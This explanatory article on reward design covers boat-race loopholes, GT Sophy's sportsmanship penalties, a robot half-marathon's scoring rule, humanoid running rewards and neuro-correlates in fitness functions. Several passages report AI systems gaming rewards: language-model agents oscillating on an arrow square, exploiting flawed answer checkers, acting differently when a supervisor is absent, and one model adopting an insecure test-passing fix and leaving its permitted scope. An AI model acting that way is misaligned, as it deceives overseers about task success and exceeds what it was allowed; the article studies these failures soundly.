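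They also suggested human feedback, with people judging the quality of whole attempts or sharing control of the boat. They thought a very small amount of feedback might have stopped the circling. This seems plausible, because anyone watching can see that the boat is not racing. Human feedback works less well when the judge cannot see what matters. Dharna and colleagues recount a 2017 experiment in which people watched a simulated robot hand on a screen and judged whether it had grasped an object. The agent learned to put the hand between the camera and the object, so that the hand only appeared to be grasping it. The researchers fixed this by adding visual cues that made depth easier to judge.

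OpenAI also suggested transfer learning. An agent trained on many similar games might infer that the goal of a racing game is usually to finish, and give less weight to the odd scoring rules of one game. OpenAI acknowledged that this inference could go wrong. An agent that has played many games with a small penalty for leaving the road may conclude that leaving the road matters little even where the stakes are much higher. If a neural network makes the inference, it may also assign high rewards to strange situations that match no sensible goal.

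### A boat race on a small grid

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) includes a miniature version of CoastRunners for experiments. The track is a ring of eight squares around a wall, and four of the squares have arrows pointing clockwise. The agent loses 1 point for each step and earns 3 for entering an arrow square in the direction of the arrow. A hidden score, which the agent never receives, represents the intended goal of going round the track. It rises with clockwise movement and falls with anticlockwise movement.

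A lap takes eight steps and earns 4 × 3 − 8 = 4 points, or half a point per step. Stepping onto an arrow square and back off it takes two steps and earns 3 − 2 = 1 point, also half a point per step. Because arrow squares alternate with plain ones, both patterns also give rewards in the same order, +2, −1, +2, −1 and so on. A learner cannot distinguish a lap from going back and forth using the rewards alone.

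Two standard learning algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, learned to go back and forth. In *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (2026), the researchers had to train agents on the hidden score to get them to sail properly round the same track, because an agent trained on the visible reward found the trick by itself.

Leike and colleagues note that the arrow reward is not based on a potential. A potential-based reward would stop the boat from gaining points by going back and forth, but if the potential depended only on the boat's position, it would also stop rewarding laps, since a lap is a closed loop. A better fix is to subtract 3 points when the boat leaves an arrow square backwards. Going back and forth then loses 2 points per round trip, and a lap still earns 4. The progress reward in Gran Turismo works the same way, since a car that reverses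 loses the metres it had gained.

### Language models in the boat race

In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) converted the gridworlds to text so that language models could play them. They first tested four models without any training on the task. At each step, each model was given the grid as text characters, the four possible moves and its own last four moves. The prompt did not include the goal or the reward. Each model played 100 episodes of 50 steps, in which perfect laps would earn 25 points of visible reward and a hidden score of 50.

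| Model | Visible reward | Hidden score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | −19.0 | −14.0 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | −19.9 | −9.1 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct, told to complete laps | 6.8 | 22.0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 9.4 | 12.7 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 24.1 | 48.4 |

Qwen3-235B-Thinking worked out from the grid that it should go round and did so almost perfectly. GPT-5-mini often ended up moving between two squares, and in one episode it kept doing so after noting that it had been oscillating. Çağatan and Zhao count this as reward hacking, but GPT-5-mini had no information about the reward, so it may not have known what to do.

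Their training experiments are better evidence, because the reward did shape the behaviour. They trained four smaller Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 to 14 billion weights, on the visible reward, comparing attempts in groups of four. Before training, all four models had strongly negative visible rewards and hidden scores. Afterwards, the two largest had a visible reward of about 22, close to the maximum of 25, and a hidden score of about 0. They had learned to step on and off a single arrow square, as had the 1.5- and 3-billion-weight models.

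Çağatan and Zhao blame poor exploration, saying the models found the trick immediately and never tried a full lap. This can be only part of the explanation in the boat race, because a model that had tried both would have received the same reward for each.

They tested several remedies, mostly in another gridworld, where the agent loses 30 points for taking a shortcut only when a supervisor is present. The designers want the agent to always avoid the shortcut. Giving credit for individual steps did not help, and neither did showing the model ten past moves instead of two. A prompt that encouraged exploration only made the model settle on the shortcut later. A small bonus for varied output changed nothing, and a larger one made the output incoherent. None of these remedies changed the reward. The shortcut still earns more when the supervisor is away, so an agent that explored more thoroughly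 would have even more reason to take it.

Models do not always find a loophole. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes training on about 750 programming problems with 26 kinds of deliberate flaw in the answer checkers. Qwen 3 models learned to exploit the flaws very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told them to look for exploits. The trick in the boat race takes two moves, so a model is likely to find it by chance early on, whereas some of the programming exploits required the model to work out how the checker operated.

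*OWE-Bench* (2026), a test of long engineering tasks, checks for the same behaviour, known as reward hacking. It counts an attempt only when the agent's commands show its purpose, for example when the agent edits the program that collects the results.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives results from a benchmark in which a model can complete tasks honestly or by crossing a stated line. Beam adopted an insecure fix that passed the tests in 6 of 44 episodes. In a hacking exercise that it could solve within the permitted scope, it stayed there in all five episodes. When leaving the scope was the only way to complete the exercise, it left in four of five.

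## Fair racing against people in Gran Turismo

The reward for progress along the track made GT Sophy faster than the best human drivers when it drove alone. Races against people also have ambiguous rules about contact between cars. Drivers accept a small amount of accidental contact. Beyond that, human judges called stewards review each incident and decide who deserves a penalty, based on details such as how the contact affected the cars afterwards. A Gran Turismo driver with a penalty has to slow to 100 km/h in certain zones of the track until the penalty time runs out.

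Sony AI's engineers therefore had to add sportsmanship, which they could not define exactly, to a reward based on distance. They also had to keep the agent from driving so politely that it lost.

### A bonus for passing

When progress was the main reward, GT Sophy did not always try to win. Wurman and colleagues found that it learned to follow an opponent that was fast enough. At a given speed, a car earns the same progress reward in second place as in first, and trying to pass risks a crash.

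The team added a bonus for gaining ground on each nearby opponent:

R = d − d′

Here d is the distance in metres along the centre line from GT Sophy's car to the opponent, and d′ is the same distance a tenth of a second later. The distance is positive when the opponent is ahead and negative when it is behind. The bonus applies only when the opponent is at most 40 metres ahead or 20 metres behind, so a car that goes from 40 metres behind an opponent to 20 metres ahead earns 60 points before weighting.

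If the opponent gains ground instead, GT Sophy loses points at the same rate. Without this deduction, a car could pass, drop back and pass again, earning points each time, like the boat circling in the lagoon. The deduction also gives the agent a reason to defend its position.

Discounting kept gains and losses from cancelling exactly. If GT Sophy gains 20 metres and loses them five seconds later, the loss counts as only about 12 metres. Some such imbalance was necessary because, by the theorem of Ng and colleagues, a bonus that cancelled exactly under discounting would have left the best policy unchanged, even if that policy was to follow the car ahead.

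But the imbalance also means that a pass can be worth making even if the opponent soon reverses it. This may partly explain why GT Sophy took the first opportunity to pass on a straight, which Wurman and colleagues describe as a weakness. Passing so early sometimes left the opponent enough room to pass back by using GT Sophy's slipstream, the area of reduced air resistance behind a car.

To measure what the bonus contributed, the researchers ran races between two teams of four cars. Cars earned 10, 8, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 points from first place to eighth, so a team needed 19.5 points to draw. Removing the bonus apparently reduced the average team score from 19.7 to 14.9. At Sarthe, the researchers switched the bonus off in the first and last chicanes, where a car could have earned it by cutting the corner.

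### Penalties for contact

The game's data showed when GT Sophy had touched another car, but not who was to blame. Sony AI's *Don’t Cross That Line! How Our AI Agent Learned Sportsmanship* (2022) describes how the team tried to deal with this.

The first reward function penalised every collision, whoever caused it. In tests against some of the best players at Polyphony Digital, the game's developer, the agent was sometimes too cautious, braking around other cars and giving way when they approached. It lost reward even for collisions that stewards would have blamed on the opponent, which encouraged it to keep its distance. Human drivers could have learned to exploit this caution.

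To show the effect more clearly, the team trained an agent with very large collision penalties. It pulled over to the side of the road, waited for the other cars to pass and then drove on alone. It lost some progress by waiting, but it could not hit anyone on an empty stretch of track.

The team then tried to penalise GT Sophy only for collisions it caused. They considered training a classifier to predict which driver was at fault, but they had too few labelled examples. Instead, they wrote rules by hand, based on the data they had and conversations with stewards.

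GT Sophy found loopholes in every version of these rules and collided with opponents without losing points. Sony AI does not describe the loopholes, but a rule that penalized only hitting a car from behind, for example, could have let the agent push cars off the track sideways. Wurman and colleagues report that as they tried to model blame more accurately, stewards and test drivers judged the resulting policies much too aggressive.

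Just over a week before the first public race, in July 2021, the agents drove against Polyphony Digital's players again. The agents pushed opponents out of the way and blocked them aggressively when they tried to pass. The feedback was that officials would disqualify such agents for poor sportsmanship.

In the remaining week, the team changed the reward to combine a small penalty for any contact with larger penalties for worse behaviour.

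| Penalty | When it applied | Size before weighting |
|---|---|---|
| Any collision | Any contact with another car | Fixed |
| Rear end | Contact with a car in front | Square of the difference in velocity |
| Unsporting collision (Sarthe only) | Rear-ending or sideswiping a car on a straight, or contact in a bend unless an opponent had hit GT Sophy from behind | Fixed |

The any-collision penalty closed the loopholes because it applied to every kind of contact. The team could keep it small because the other two penalties dealt with the clearest cases of bad driving. The rear-end penalty is 25 times larger for hitting the car in front at a speed difference of 10 metres per second than at a difference of 2. The team added the unsporting-collision penalty at Sarthe because raising the any-collision penalty there had made the agent very timid.

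These penalties discouraged contact but did not forbid it. Lee, Seno and colleagues (2025), in *A Champion-level Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Competitive Racing in Gran Turismo*, give the weights for a later agent with a similar reward. The agent earns 3 points for each metre it gains on an opponent, and loses 6 points plus half the square of the speed difference for each step with contact.

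If speeds are in metres per second, the agent loses 8 points for one step of contact at a speed difference of 2 metres per second. A bump that sent the opponent back by 20 metres would earn it a passing bonus of 60 points. The agent would also risk losing control of its own car, which makes bumping less attractive. Whether bumping raises its total score still depends on the weights, and the designers have to find suitable weights by testing.

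The penalty for any collision had made the early agent drive timidly, but the later agent raced competitively under the same penalty. Sony AI says this was because GT Sophy had become better at driving near other cars and had trained against better opponents.

GT Sophy's driving improved partly because it received better information about its opponents. An early version sensed them through virtual rays that measured only distance, so it could not tell directly whether a car ahead was slowing down. The final version received the position, velocity and acceleration of each nearby car. An agent that can predict what other cars will do can drive closer to them without hitting them, so a penalty for contact gives it less reason to stay away.

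Wurman and colleagues later tested the penalties by training some agents without the any-collision penalty and others with no collision penalties at all. Teams of these agents raced at Sarthe against four copies of the GT Sophy that had competed in October 2021. The researchers compared team scores with the number of "questionable collisions", a rough indication of how many penalties stewards might have given. Agents trained with fewer penalties were notably more aggressive. Test drivers and stewards judged all the altered versions much too unsportsmanlike.

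### Training opponents

GT Sophy's behaviour also depended on which opponents it raced in training. Racing only against copies of itself was not enough, though many game-playing programs improve this way. A person entering a difficult corner may brake a fraction of a second earlier than GT Sophy would. An agent that has raced only its own copies hasn't learned to allow for this, so it may hit the car in front and receive a penalty. In chess, by contrast, a player isn't penalised for an opponent's poor move.

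The team therefore used a mix of the game's built-in drivers and well-behaved agents from earlier experiments. To test this choice, they trained five agents against each of three groups of opponents and raced them against the October version at Sarthe.

Agents trained on the mixture had the best team scores and the fewest questionable collisions. Those trained only against the built-in drivers had middling scores and caused many collisions, because the built-in drivers behaved too much alike to prepare them for other opponents. Agents trained against aggressive opponents learned that being near another car usually led to a collision, so they kept away and were not very competitive.

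The experiment shows that a designer cannot judge a reward for sportsmanship by its formula alone. Similar collision penalties produced both reckless and timid drivers, depending on which opponents the drivers faced in training. Sony AI found the results so sensitive to this choice that the team picked the opponents by hand.

Ordinary races also gave GT Sophy too little practice at some skills. To practise slipstreaming, it had to be close behind an opponent on a long straight, which might happen only a few times in a race or not at all. If that opponent always kept to the right, GT Sophy would learn to pass only on the left. A retired Gran Turismo competitor helped the team identify the situations most likely to decide a race, and GT Sophy practised variations of them throughout its training.

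### Two races against the same four drivers

Four copies of GT Sophy raced four of the world's best Gran Turismo drivers on 2 July 2021 and again on 21 October. Each event had three races, and the last one, at Sarthe, counted for double points.

| | GT Sophy team | Human team |
|---|---|---|
| July: points | 70 | 86 |
| July: penalties for collisions | 2, and 1 warning | 1 |
| October: points | 104 | 52 |
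| October: penalties for contact at Sarthe | 2 | 1, and 2 warnings |

Both teams also received several smaller penalties in October for leaving the course. GT Sophy received one more contact penalty than the human drivers in each row of the table, though the numbers are too small for a firm comparison. It raced within limits that the stewards accepted, but no more cleanly than its human opponents.

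According to Gran Turismo's official timeline, GT Sophy had the best lap time in all three races in July. It won the first two and led 40 points to 38 before the third, at Sarthe, where the human drivers finished first, second, fifth and seventh. Sony AI's *The Race to Turn a World-class AI into a World Champion* (2022) traces the defeat to three faults.

GT Sophy drove too slowly when an opponent was 40 to 80 metres ahead, even though a car that far away posed no danger. One of its cars set the fastest lap of the night only after it had spun off and was driving alone. The training data contained few situations with a car at that distance. The agent also relied too much on an input that showed only whether a car was within 75 metres, and too little on the car's exact distance and speed.

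GT Sophy also gave way when challenged. On the last lap, one of its cars used Tomoaki Yamanaka's slipstream to pass him for second place. When he tried to retake the place on the next straight, the car braked and let him through. GT Sophy had little experience of defending because its training opponents had been too slow to catch up once it had passed them.

The spin had a different cause. Each car used one policy for driving alone and another for traffic. In the middle of a turn, one car switched from the faster policy to the more cautious one, which could not handle how fast the car was already going.

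The team had 111 days before the rematch. They trained a single, deeper network for both kinds of driving, removed the misleading input and added practice at catching cars further ahead. They also built stronger training opponents that could fight back. GT Sophy took first and second place in all three October races. At Sarthe, one of its cars fell to last place after a collision at the start, then passed Yamanaka for the lead on the fourth lap and won.

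Most of these repairs left the team's goals for GT Sophy unchanged. GT Sophy already lost progress when it hesitated behind a distant car, and lost passing bonus when it let Yamanaka through. The reward therefore discouraged both mistakes, but GT Sophy had met too few similar situations to learn to avoid them.

### How the team chose a policy

GT Sophy's skills kept fluctuating after its overall performance stopped improving, so a later version might be slightly better at passing in the slipstream and slightly worse in a chicane. The last version trained was therefore not necessarily the best one to race. Wurman and colleagues describe how the team saved thousands of policies and narrowed them down in stages.

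A computer compared the policies on lap time, time off the course and collisions, and discarded those that another policy beat overall. The remaining policies went through tests of speed and particular skills, such as starting in a crowd. After July, the team added tests for slowing down behind a distant car and for braking when an opponent tried to pass.

A committee then studied the rankings, graphs and videos and chose a few policies that seemed competitive and well behaved. These raced against one another under the scoring system for the public event, and the committee used the points and collision figures to choose the finalists. Test drivers at Polyphony Digital raced against the finalists, and the team considered the drivers' subjective reports when making the final decision.

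The start at Sarthe was especially hard to judge. Eight cars accelerate from a standstill into a narrow chicane, where human drivers almost inevitably bump each other. The team tried many versions of the reward to find one that made the agent start in a way test drivers considered acceptable, without losing too many places. In October, GT Sophy drove the first 2,100 metres with a policy chosen for its good starts, then switched to a slightly more competitive one. The car that started at the front still collided with a human driver in the first chicane and fell to last place, but it recovered to win.

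The reward covered distance, position relative to nearby cars and several kinds of contact, but not whether other drivers considered GT Sophy's behaviour fair, which was part of the goal. Two policies could have similar collision figures while one was much less pleasant to race against. The team never found a formula for that difference, so they asked people who could recognise it to judge the policies. This happened after training, so the judges could only choose among behaviours the reward had already produced. When every candidate was too aggressive, as happened before the July race, the team had to change the training and start again.

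### Sportsmanship in later versions

Five years later, Sony AI still described sportsmanship as the hardest problem in the project. Sony AI's *From Hypothesis to Reality* says the main challenge after the 2022 research paper was to make the commercial version of the agent stable enough to race people of all abilities.

Later research often replaces the stewards with simpler measures. Lee and colleagues trained an agent that drives using camera images and onboard sensors, and checked its sportsmanship by the total time it spent touching other cars. For the final tests, they took the versions that had less contact than a human champion had in their worst race, and chose those with the largest winning margins. At Sarthe, the agent beat most of the champion's results but spent more time in contact with other cars overall. They attribute the extra contact to chance differences at the crowded first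 corner. A limit based on the champion's worst race also lets an agent have more contact than the champion usually does.

Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, asked language models to write a reward for an agent that would win races, obey the rules and show good sportsmanship. Each run had four rounds of writing rewards and training agents. Another AI model compared the agents and chose the best. In one version, a person then commented on that agent's driving.

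The researchers set limits on contact and off-course time, using the worst figures from five GT Sophy agents. With human comments, the final agents from all ten runs stayed within these limits, and three finished higher than GT Sophy on average. When a language model wrote the comments instead, only three of the ten runs stayed within the limits, and one did better than GT Sophy. Without human comments, the language models could still produce fast drivers but were much less reliable at producing fair ones.

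Ma and colleagues also adjusted the weights in two poor rewards until their values almost perfectly matched those of a good one. In one case, the retrained agent finished higher but collided more. So two rewards can match closely on a sample of driving and still produce different behaviour in agents trained on them.

The GT Sophy reward used for comparison again included a rule for judging fault, despite earlier trouble with loopholes. It also kept a fixed penalty for any contact, so a collision was penalised even if the rule misjudged who was at fault.

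Other researchers at Sony have treated driving style as a matter of preference. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on people's choices between pairs of recorded attempts. In Gran Turismo 7, their method captured distinct driving styles better than the standard way of learning from such choices.

*Coachable Agents for Interactive Gameplay* (Capobianco, van Seijen and colleagues, 2026) lets the user set the agent's level of aggression after training. The reward includes a penalty region around each opponent, and two numbers control its size. During training, the agent receives these numbers as inputs and practises with many values. A user can then change them to make the same agent drive more or less aggressively, so the designers no longer have to choose one level for everyone.

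## The scoring rule of the 2026 Beijing humanoid half marathon

On 19 April 2026, more than 100 teams entered two-legged robots in a half marathon through Beijing E-Town, a development zone in the south-east of the city. Some robots steered themselves, and people steered the others by remote control. All competed for the same title, but the organisers multiplied each remote-controlled robot's time by 1.2 because they wanted robots that could run without an operator. Sony AI's engineers made a similar change when they extended a reward for speed to cover sportsmanship.

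This score compared whole robots and the teams behind them. The teams acted as the optimisers. They could change a robot's legs, motors and software, but they got only one official score a year.

### Net time, penalties and a coefficient

The course was 21.0975 kilometres long, the standard half-marathon distance. Sun (2025), in *2026北京亦庄人形机器人半程马拉松将实现人机共跑*, reported the provisional formulas four months before the race:

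autonomous robot: score = net time + penalties

remote-controlled robot: score = 1.2 × net time + penalties

The lowest score wins. Because the coefficient applies only to the running time, a one-minute penalty costs both kinds of robot one minute.

A robot's net time runs from its own start. According to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Who is Winner?* (2026), one robot set off every 30 seconds, and mats along the course tracked each robot's progress through an electronic chip. A judge followed each robot in a golf cart and noted rule violations, battery changes and penalty times. The Next Web's *A humanoid robot just beat the human half-marathon world record* (2026) reports 112 teams. At 30-second intervals, the last would have started more than 55 minutes after the first, so the order in which robots crossed the line was a poor guide to their net times.

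Other rules limited human help. Operators of remote-controlled robots had to stay in their vehicles unless they had a pressing reason to get out. Li (2026) reports that people could intervene with autonomous robots in only four kinds of situation.

### How the coefficient decided the winner

A remote-controlled Lightning, a model made by the Chinese phone company Honor, crossed the line first in 48 minutes 19 seconds (CGTN, 2026). An autonomous Lightning took 50 minutes 26 seconds but won the title, because the coefficient raised the remote-controlled robot's time to about 57 minutes 59 seconds.

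Penalties aside, the coefficient only had to exceed 1.044, the ratio of the autonomous robot's 3,026 seconds to the remote-controlled robot's 2,899, to produce the same winner. A larger coefficient mattered only for the places below first. The next two autonomous robots finished in about 51 and 53 minutes, according to Associated Press' *Humanoid robot wins Beijing half-marathon, defeating the human world record* (2026).

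| Coefficient | Score of the fastest remote-controlled robot | Its place |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 48:19 | First |
| 1.05 | 50:44 | Second |
| 1.08 | 52:11 | Third |
| 1.20 | 57:59 | Outside the top three |

With a coefficient of 1.2, the remote-controlled robot would have had to finish in under 42:02 to win.

In Xinhua's *Humanoid robot surpasses human half-marathon world record in Beijing* (2026), Liang Liang, deputy secretary-general of the Chinese Institute of Electronics, said the coefficient was meant to encourage work on autonomous navigation. Liang considers this a foundation for using humanoid robots in more areas of daily life.

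A team that expects to finish either way gets a better score with autonomy if it makes the robot less than 20% slower. Honor's autonomous robot was only 4.4% slower than its remote-controlled one, which suggests that the best teams were well within this limit. However, this is a single pair of robots, and they may have differed in other ways.

The choice is harder for a team whose robot might lose its way. The coefficient adds 30 minutes to a remote-controlled run of two and a half hours, but an autonomous robot that never finishes gets no time. The formula also gives no credit for partial autonomy, so a team that automates most of the steering but needs an operator at difficult corners gets the same coefficient as a team whose operator steers all the way.

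About 40% of the teams chose autonomy, which *Letter from China* (Zhou, 2026) credits to the new rule. The rule probably helped, but navigation software was also improving, and there was no similar race without the coefficient for comparison. Most teams still accepted the extra 20%.

Organisers can also make autonomy compulsory, as the World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing did for running events in August 2026. *Autonomous Track Racing with a Commercially Available Humanoid* (Inami, Sato et al., 2026) reports that only seven of the 35 robots in the 1,500 metres finished. A coefficient, by contrast, lets teams without reliable navigation take part and still gives them a reason to develop it.

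### The rules in 2025

The first race, in April 2025, had no such coefficient. The Beijing Municipal Government's *World's First Humanoid Robot Half Marathon to Be Held in Beijing E-Town* (2025) describes a ranking by completion time, with ten minutes added each time a team replaced its robot. Teams could use remote control or autonomy without affecting their score. The rules rewarded robots that could complete the course, which was the main difficulty at the time. Only six of 20 teams finished, and the winner, Tiangong Ultra, took 2 hours 40 minutes 42 seconds.

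A year later, the winning time was less than a third of that. Under the 2025 rule, the remote-controlled Lightning would have won. Li quotes an organiser as saying that the first race had proved robots could run a half marathon, and the second encouraged them to run it by themselves.

The next race is on 18 April 2027. When registration opened in August, the organisers had not yet announced its rules, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *2027 Beijing E-Town Humanoid Robot Half Marathon Opens Global Registration* (2026).

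### What a time below the human record shows

Both Lightning robots beat the human world record of 57:20, which the Ugandan runner Jacob Kiplimo had set a month earlier. Sun writes that the race was meant to encourage the ability to perceive the surroundings, make decisions in real time, and run stably for a long time.

The result is strong evidence of the third. The winner averaged 25 km/h for 50 minutes on a course that, according to Zhou, had 22 turns, slopes of up to 8% and 100 metres of climbing. The robot's motors had to deliver high power without overheating, so Honor had built a liquid-cooling system for them.

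The time is weaker evidence of perception and decision-making. The remote-controlled robot was faster still, so a robot could beat the human record without navigating for itself. The autonomous robots did navigate, but they had a premapped course and a crew of handlers (Scientific American, 2026). Barriers or strips of greenery also separated them from the human runners. Following a known route in a separate lane is much easier than finding a way through an unfamiliar, crowded street.

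People also helped at least one of the fastest robots. Staff had to lift it up after it hit a barrier near the finish and fell. The Next Web and Smithsonian magazine's *A Humanoid Robot Just Beat the Human World Record* (2026) identify this robot as the autonomous winner, while BroBible (2026) identifies it as the remote-controlled one. If it was the winner, its time includes a recovery that needed human help.

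The roboticist Avik De argues in *Honor's humanoid ran the fastest half-marathon* (2026) that machines and people have such different capabilities and constraints that there was never a reason to expect their times to be related. A robot team can fit longer legs or a bigger cooling pump, and the rules allowed battery changes.

The organisers' larger aim was useful robots. Liang told Zhou that robots "don't run just for the sake of running" and that the race should help bring the technology to market. Alan Fern, a roboticist at Oregon State University, thinks the result mostly reflects China's strength in manufacturing robot hardware. He finds it much less obvious how running translates into productivity. A finishing time doesn't measure whether a robot can use its hands, for example.

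Besides using the robots' times, the organisers gave separate awards for endurance, gait, design and perception. They also held a rescue-themed contest the day before the race. The Beijing Municipal Government's *Humans and Robots to Run Same Course* (2026) describes the contest's course of 17 obstacles based on disaster scenes.

### The reward for a single step

Engineers who train a running robot rarely use its finishing time as the reward. The time comes too late to guide individual decisions, and an untrained robot falls long before it finishes. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.8-metre humanoid in simulated 20-second episodes in *Push the Limit*. They used a discount factor of 0.99 per step, which gives a horizon of 100 steps, or two seconds.

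GT Sophy earned points for every metre of progress, but a running robot usually earns them for matching a commanded velocity. During training, the program asks for many different speeds and directions. An operator or a navigation program can then use the same policy to sprint, slow down for a corner or stop. These are some of the terms that Huang and colleagues used:

| What the term measures | Weight |
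|---|---|
| Match with the commanded velocity | 5 |
| Movement in the commanded direction | 3 |
| Forward speed | 2 |
| Upright torso | 1 |
| Feet less than 20 cm apart | −5 |
| Foot sliding | −0.2 |
| Change in the policy's output between steps | −0.1 |
| Motor power, squared | −0.005 |

The weights do not rank the terms by importance, because the quantities have different units. Squared motor power can be a very large number, so it can matter even with a small weight.

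The velocity term shrinks exponentially as the error grows. A common form is

r = exp(−e² / σ²)

where e is the difference between the actual and commanded velocity and σ sets the tolerance. With σ at 0.5 metres per second, an error of 0.1 earns 96% of the maximum, an error of 0.5 earns 37% and an error of 1 earns 2%. Running too fast costs as much as running too slowly. Huang and colleagues also included a bonus for forward speed, which favours the faster error.

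The terms for balance and smoothness keep the robot on its feet and protect its motors, but a robot can satisfy them by standing still. In *A Gait Driven Reinforcement Learning Framework for Humanoid Robots* (2025), a simulated robot trained with a standard example reward kept its balance but stood still when commanded to walk at 0.625 metres per second. A likely reason is that, with σ at 0.5 in the velocity formula, standing still under that command earns 21% of the velocity reward with little risk of a fall. Adding a gait planner and rewards for following its steps got the robot to walk.

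### Rewards that fail at a sprint

A reward can work at walking pace and fail at higher speeds. Designers usually reward turning by comparing the torso's rate of rotation with the commanded rate. Above about 4 metres per second, each stride twists the torso back and forth, and this motion swamps the slower turn. Huang and colleagues therefore rewarded the direction in which the robot was travelling:

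r = exp(−e / 0.49) − 0.1e, with e = 1 − cos θ

Here θ is the angle between the robot's direction of travel and the target direction. The reward is 1 when the two directions match, about 0.75 when they differ by 30 degrees and almost zero at 90 degrees.

They trained two policies that differed only in this term and commanded both to run at 6.5 metres per second around a circle with a target radius of 18.6 metres. In simulation, the radius was 24.2 metres with the new term and 146.7 metres with the usual one. The policy with the new term also leaned more than 13 degrees into the turn, although no term directly rewarded leaning and the reward for an upright torso discouraged it.

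Huang and colleagues also wanted the robot to run like a person. They trained additional networks to distinguish its movements from motion-capture recordings of people, and used the networks' output as a style reward, which made up 20% of the total reward. When the style reward could be negative, the policy learned to end episodes early, presumably by falling, because this stopped the negative rewards. The researchers fixed this by converting the style score to a number that is never below zero. A lighter version of their robot later ran 100 metres in 14 seconds.

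Other teams give the robot a more exact motion to follow. *Chasing Stability* (2025) computes a running motion without human recordings and adds a stability condition from control theory to the reward, so that the robot earns more for returning to that motion after an error. In *Chasing Autonomy* (2026), Olkin, Compton and colleagues compared several reference motions and reward structures. The best combination used this kind of reward with human motion they had optimised for the robot, and reached 3.3 metres per second on a Unitree G1, a commercially available humanoid.

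### Heat and the choice of pace

Inami and colleagues also used a G1 at the August games. Before they dealt with overheating, the robot's protection system stopped the motors after about 50 metres and the robot fell.

Motor temperature is hard to simulate, so the team instead penalised the square of the torque at the hip, which is roughly proportional to the heat produced there. They added penalties for the knees and ankles to keep the policy from shifting the load to other joints. At running speeds, the hip penalty was at least five times as large for the endurance policy as for the sprint policy. The reward therefore depended on the length of the race, although neither policy was rewarded for finishing sooner.

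The team set the pace separately, by limiting the speed that the navigation program could request. For the 1,500 metres, they set a constant limit of 4 metres per second. The robot averaged 3.23 metres per second and finished seventh in 7 minutes 43.89 seconds. Its motor electronics peaked at 119°C, one degree below the temperature at which a safety program would have slowed it down. For the 100 metres, the team set the limit at 5.6 metres per second, and the safety program began slowing the robot about two seconds before the finish.

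## Measurements of an artificial brain as part of its fitness

A fitness function can score the network that controls an agent, just as a penalty on hip torque scores how a running robot's body works, apart from how fast it runs. A neuro-correlate is a measurement of that network, such as its size or how much information it combines, taken separately from the agent's performance on its task.

*Information-theoretic Neuro-correlates Boost Evolution of Cognitive Systems* (Schossau, Adami and Hintze, 2015) tested whether adding a neuro-correlate to the fitness function helps evolution find better agents. In earlier experiments with one of its two tasks, only about 10% of populations had produced a perfect agent, and the others usually stopped improving at about 80% of the maximum score.

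A population can get stuck when an improvement takes several mutations that don't help individually. One mutation might give a network a memory of which way an object is moving, but the agent's score doesn't rise until another mutation connects that memory to its motors. In the meantime, the first mutation can disappear by chance. If fitness also depends on the network's memory, selection can preserve the mutation until the agent can use it.

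### How much a neuro-correlate is worth

Schossau and colleagues calculated fitness as

fitness = 1.1ᵖ × (1 + k/K)

Here p is the agent's performance, such as its number of correct trials out of 80, k is its neuro-correlate, and K is the highest value k could take in theory.

Each extra correct trial raises fitness by 10%. The bracket ranges from 1 to 2, so a maximal neuro-correlate doubles fitness. The number of correct trials with the same effect is the n for which 1.1ⁿ = 2:

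n = ln 2 / ln 1.1 ≈ 7.3

An agent with 70 correct trials and a maximal neuro-correlate is therefore fitter than one with 77 correct trials and a neuro-correlate of zero, but less fit than one with 78.

Because fitness is exponential in performance, a given increase in the neuro-correlate raises fitness as much as the same fixed gain in performance, however well the agent already performs. If fitness were instead p × (1 + k/K), an agent that got half its trials right and had a maximal neuro-correlate would be as fit as a perfect agent with a neuro-correlate of zero.

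Some neuro-correlates could not earn an agent the full 7.3 trials. The genomes encoding the networks were 2,000 to 20,000 bytes long. If K was 20,000 for genome length, growing from the shortest genome to the longest was worth about 6.3 trials. For the density of connections, K was the density of a network in which every neuron connects to every other. The densities that Schossau and colleagues plot for block catching reach only about 0.3 of that, which is worth about 2.8 trials. The formula rewarded some measurements more strongly than others, which makes it harder to compare how useful they were.

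### Two tasks and eight measurements

In the first task, blocks fall one at a time, moving diagonally through a 20-by-20 grid towards an agent on the bottom row. The agent should catch small blocks and avoid large ones. It has only four sensors, and a single reading doesn't show which way the block is moving, so the agent has to compare readings over time.

In the second task, the agent produces a string of zeros and ones that should be as unpredictable as possible. Its network contains no random elements, and its only input is a bit that alternates between 0 and 1 for 500 steps. The agent's score is the number of symbols left after a compression program shortens the string, so a repetitive string scores low.

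The networks consisted of neurons that were either on or off, connected by logic gates. For each version of the fitness function, Schossau and colleagues ran evolution 128 times, each for 10,000 generations with a population of 100. They added one neuro-correlate at a time and compared the results with a control in which fitness was 1.1ᵖ alone.

| Measurement | What it captures | Block catching | Random numbers |
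|---|---|---|---|
| Potential brain size | Length of the genome | Helped | Helped |
| Diameter | Steps between the two neurons that are furthest apart | Helped | Helped |
| Density | Share of possible connections that exist | Hurt | Helped |
| Sparseness | The converse of density | Helped | Hurt |
| Information integration | Information that the network processes as a whole, beyond what its neurons process separately | Helped | Helped |
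| Representation | Information about the world in the network's internal state, beyond what the sensors currently provide | Helped | Not defined |
| Sensor prediction | How well current sensor readings predict the next ones | Did not help | Did not help |
| Action prediction | How well current sensor readings predict the next action | Did not help | Did not help |

Representation is

R = I(E : M | S)

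which is the information that the internal state M gives about the environment E when the sensor reading S is already known. Suppose a reading fits a block moving left and a block moving right equally well. An agent whose memory records the direction has one bit of representation, and an agent without that memory has none. In the random-number task there is no outside world to represent.

Two neurons that each copy the other's last state illustrate information integration. If they start in random states, each neuron's state gives no information about its own next state. But together the two states completely determine both next states, so the pair processes two bits that neither neuron processes alone.

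The standard measure of integration requires comparing every way of dividing a network into parts, which is infeasible for more than about 24 neurons. The 302 neurons of the worm *C. elegans* could be divided in about 10⁴⁵⁷ ways. Schossau and colleagues therefore used a single division, in which each neuron is its own part.

### Which measurements helped

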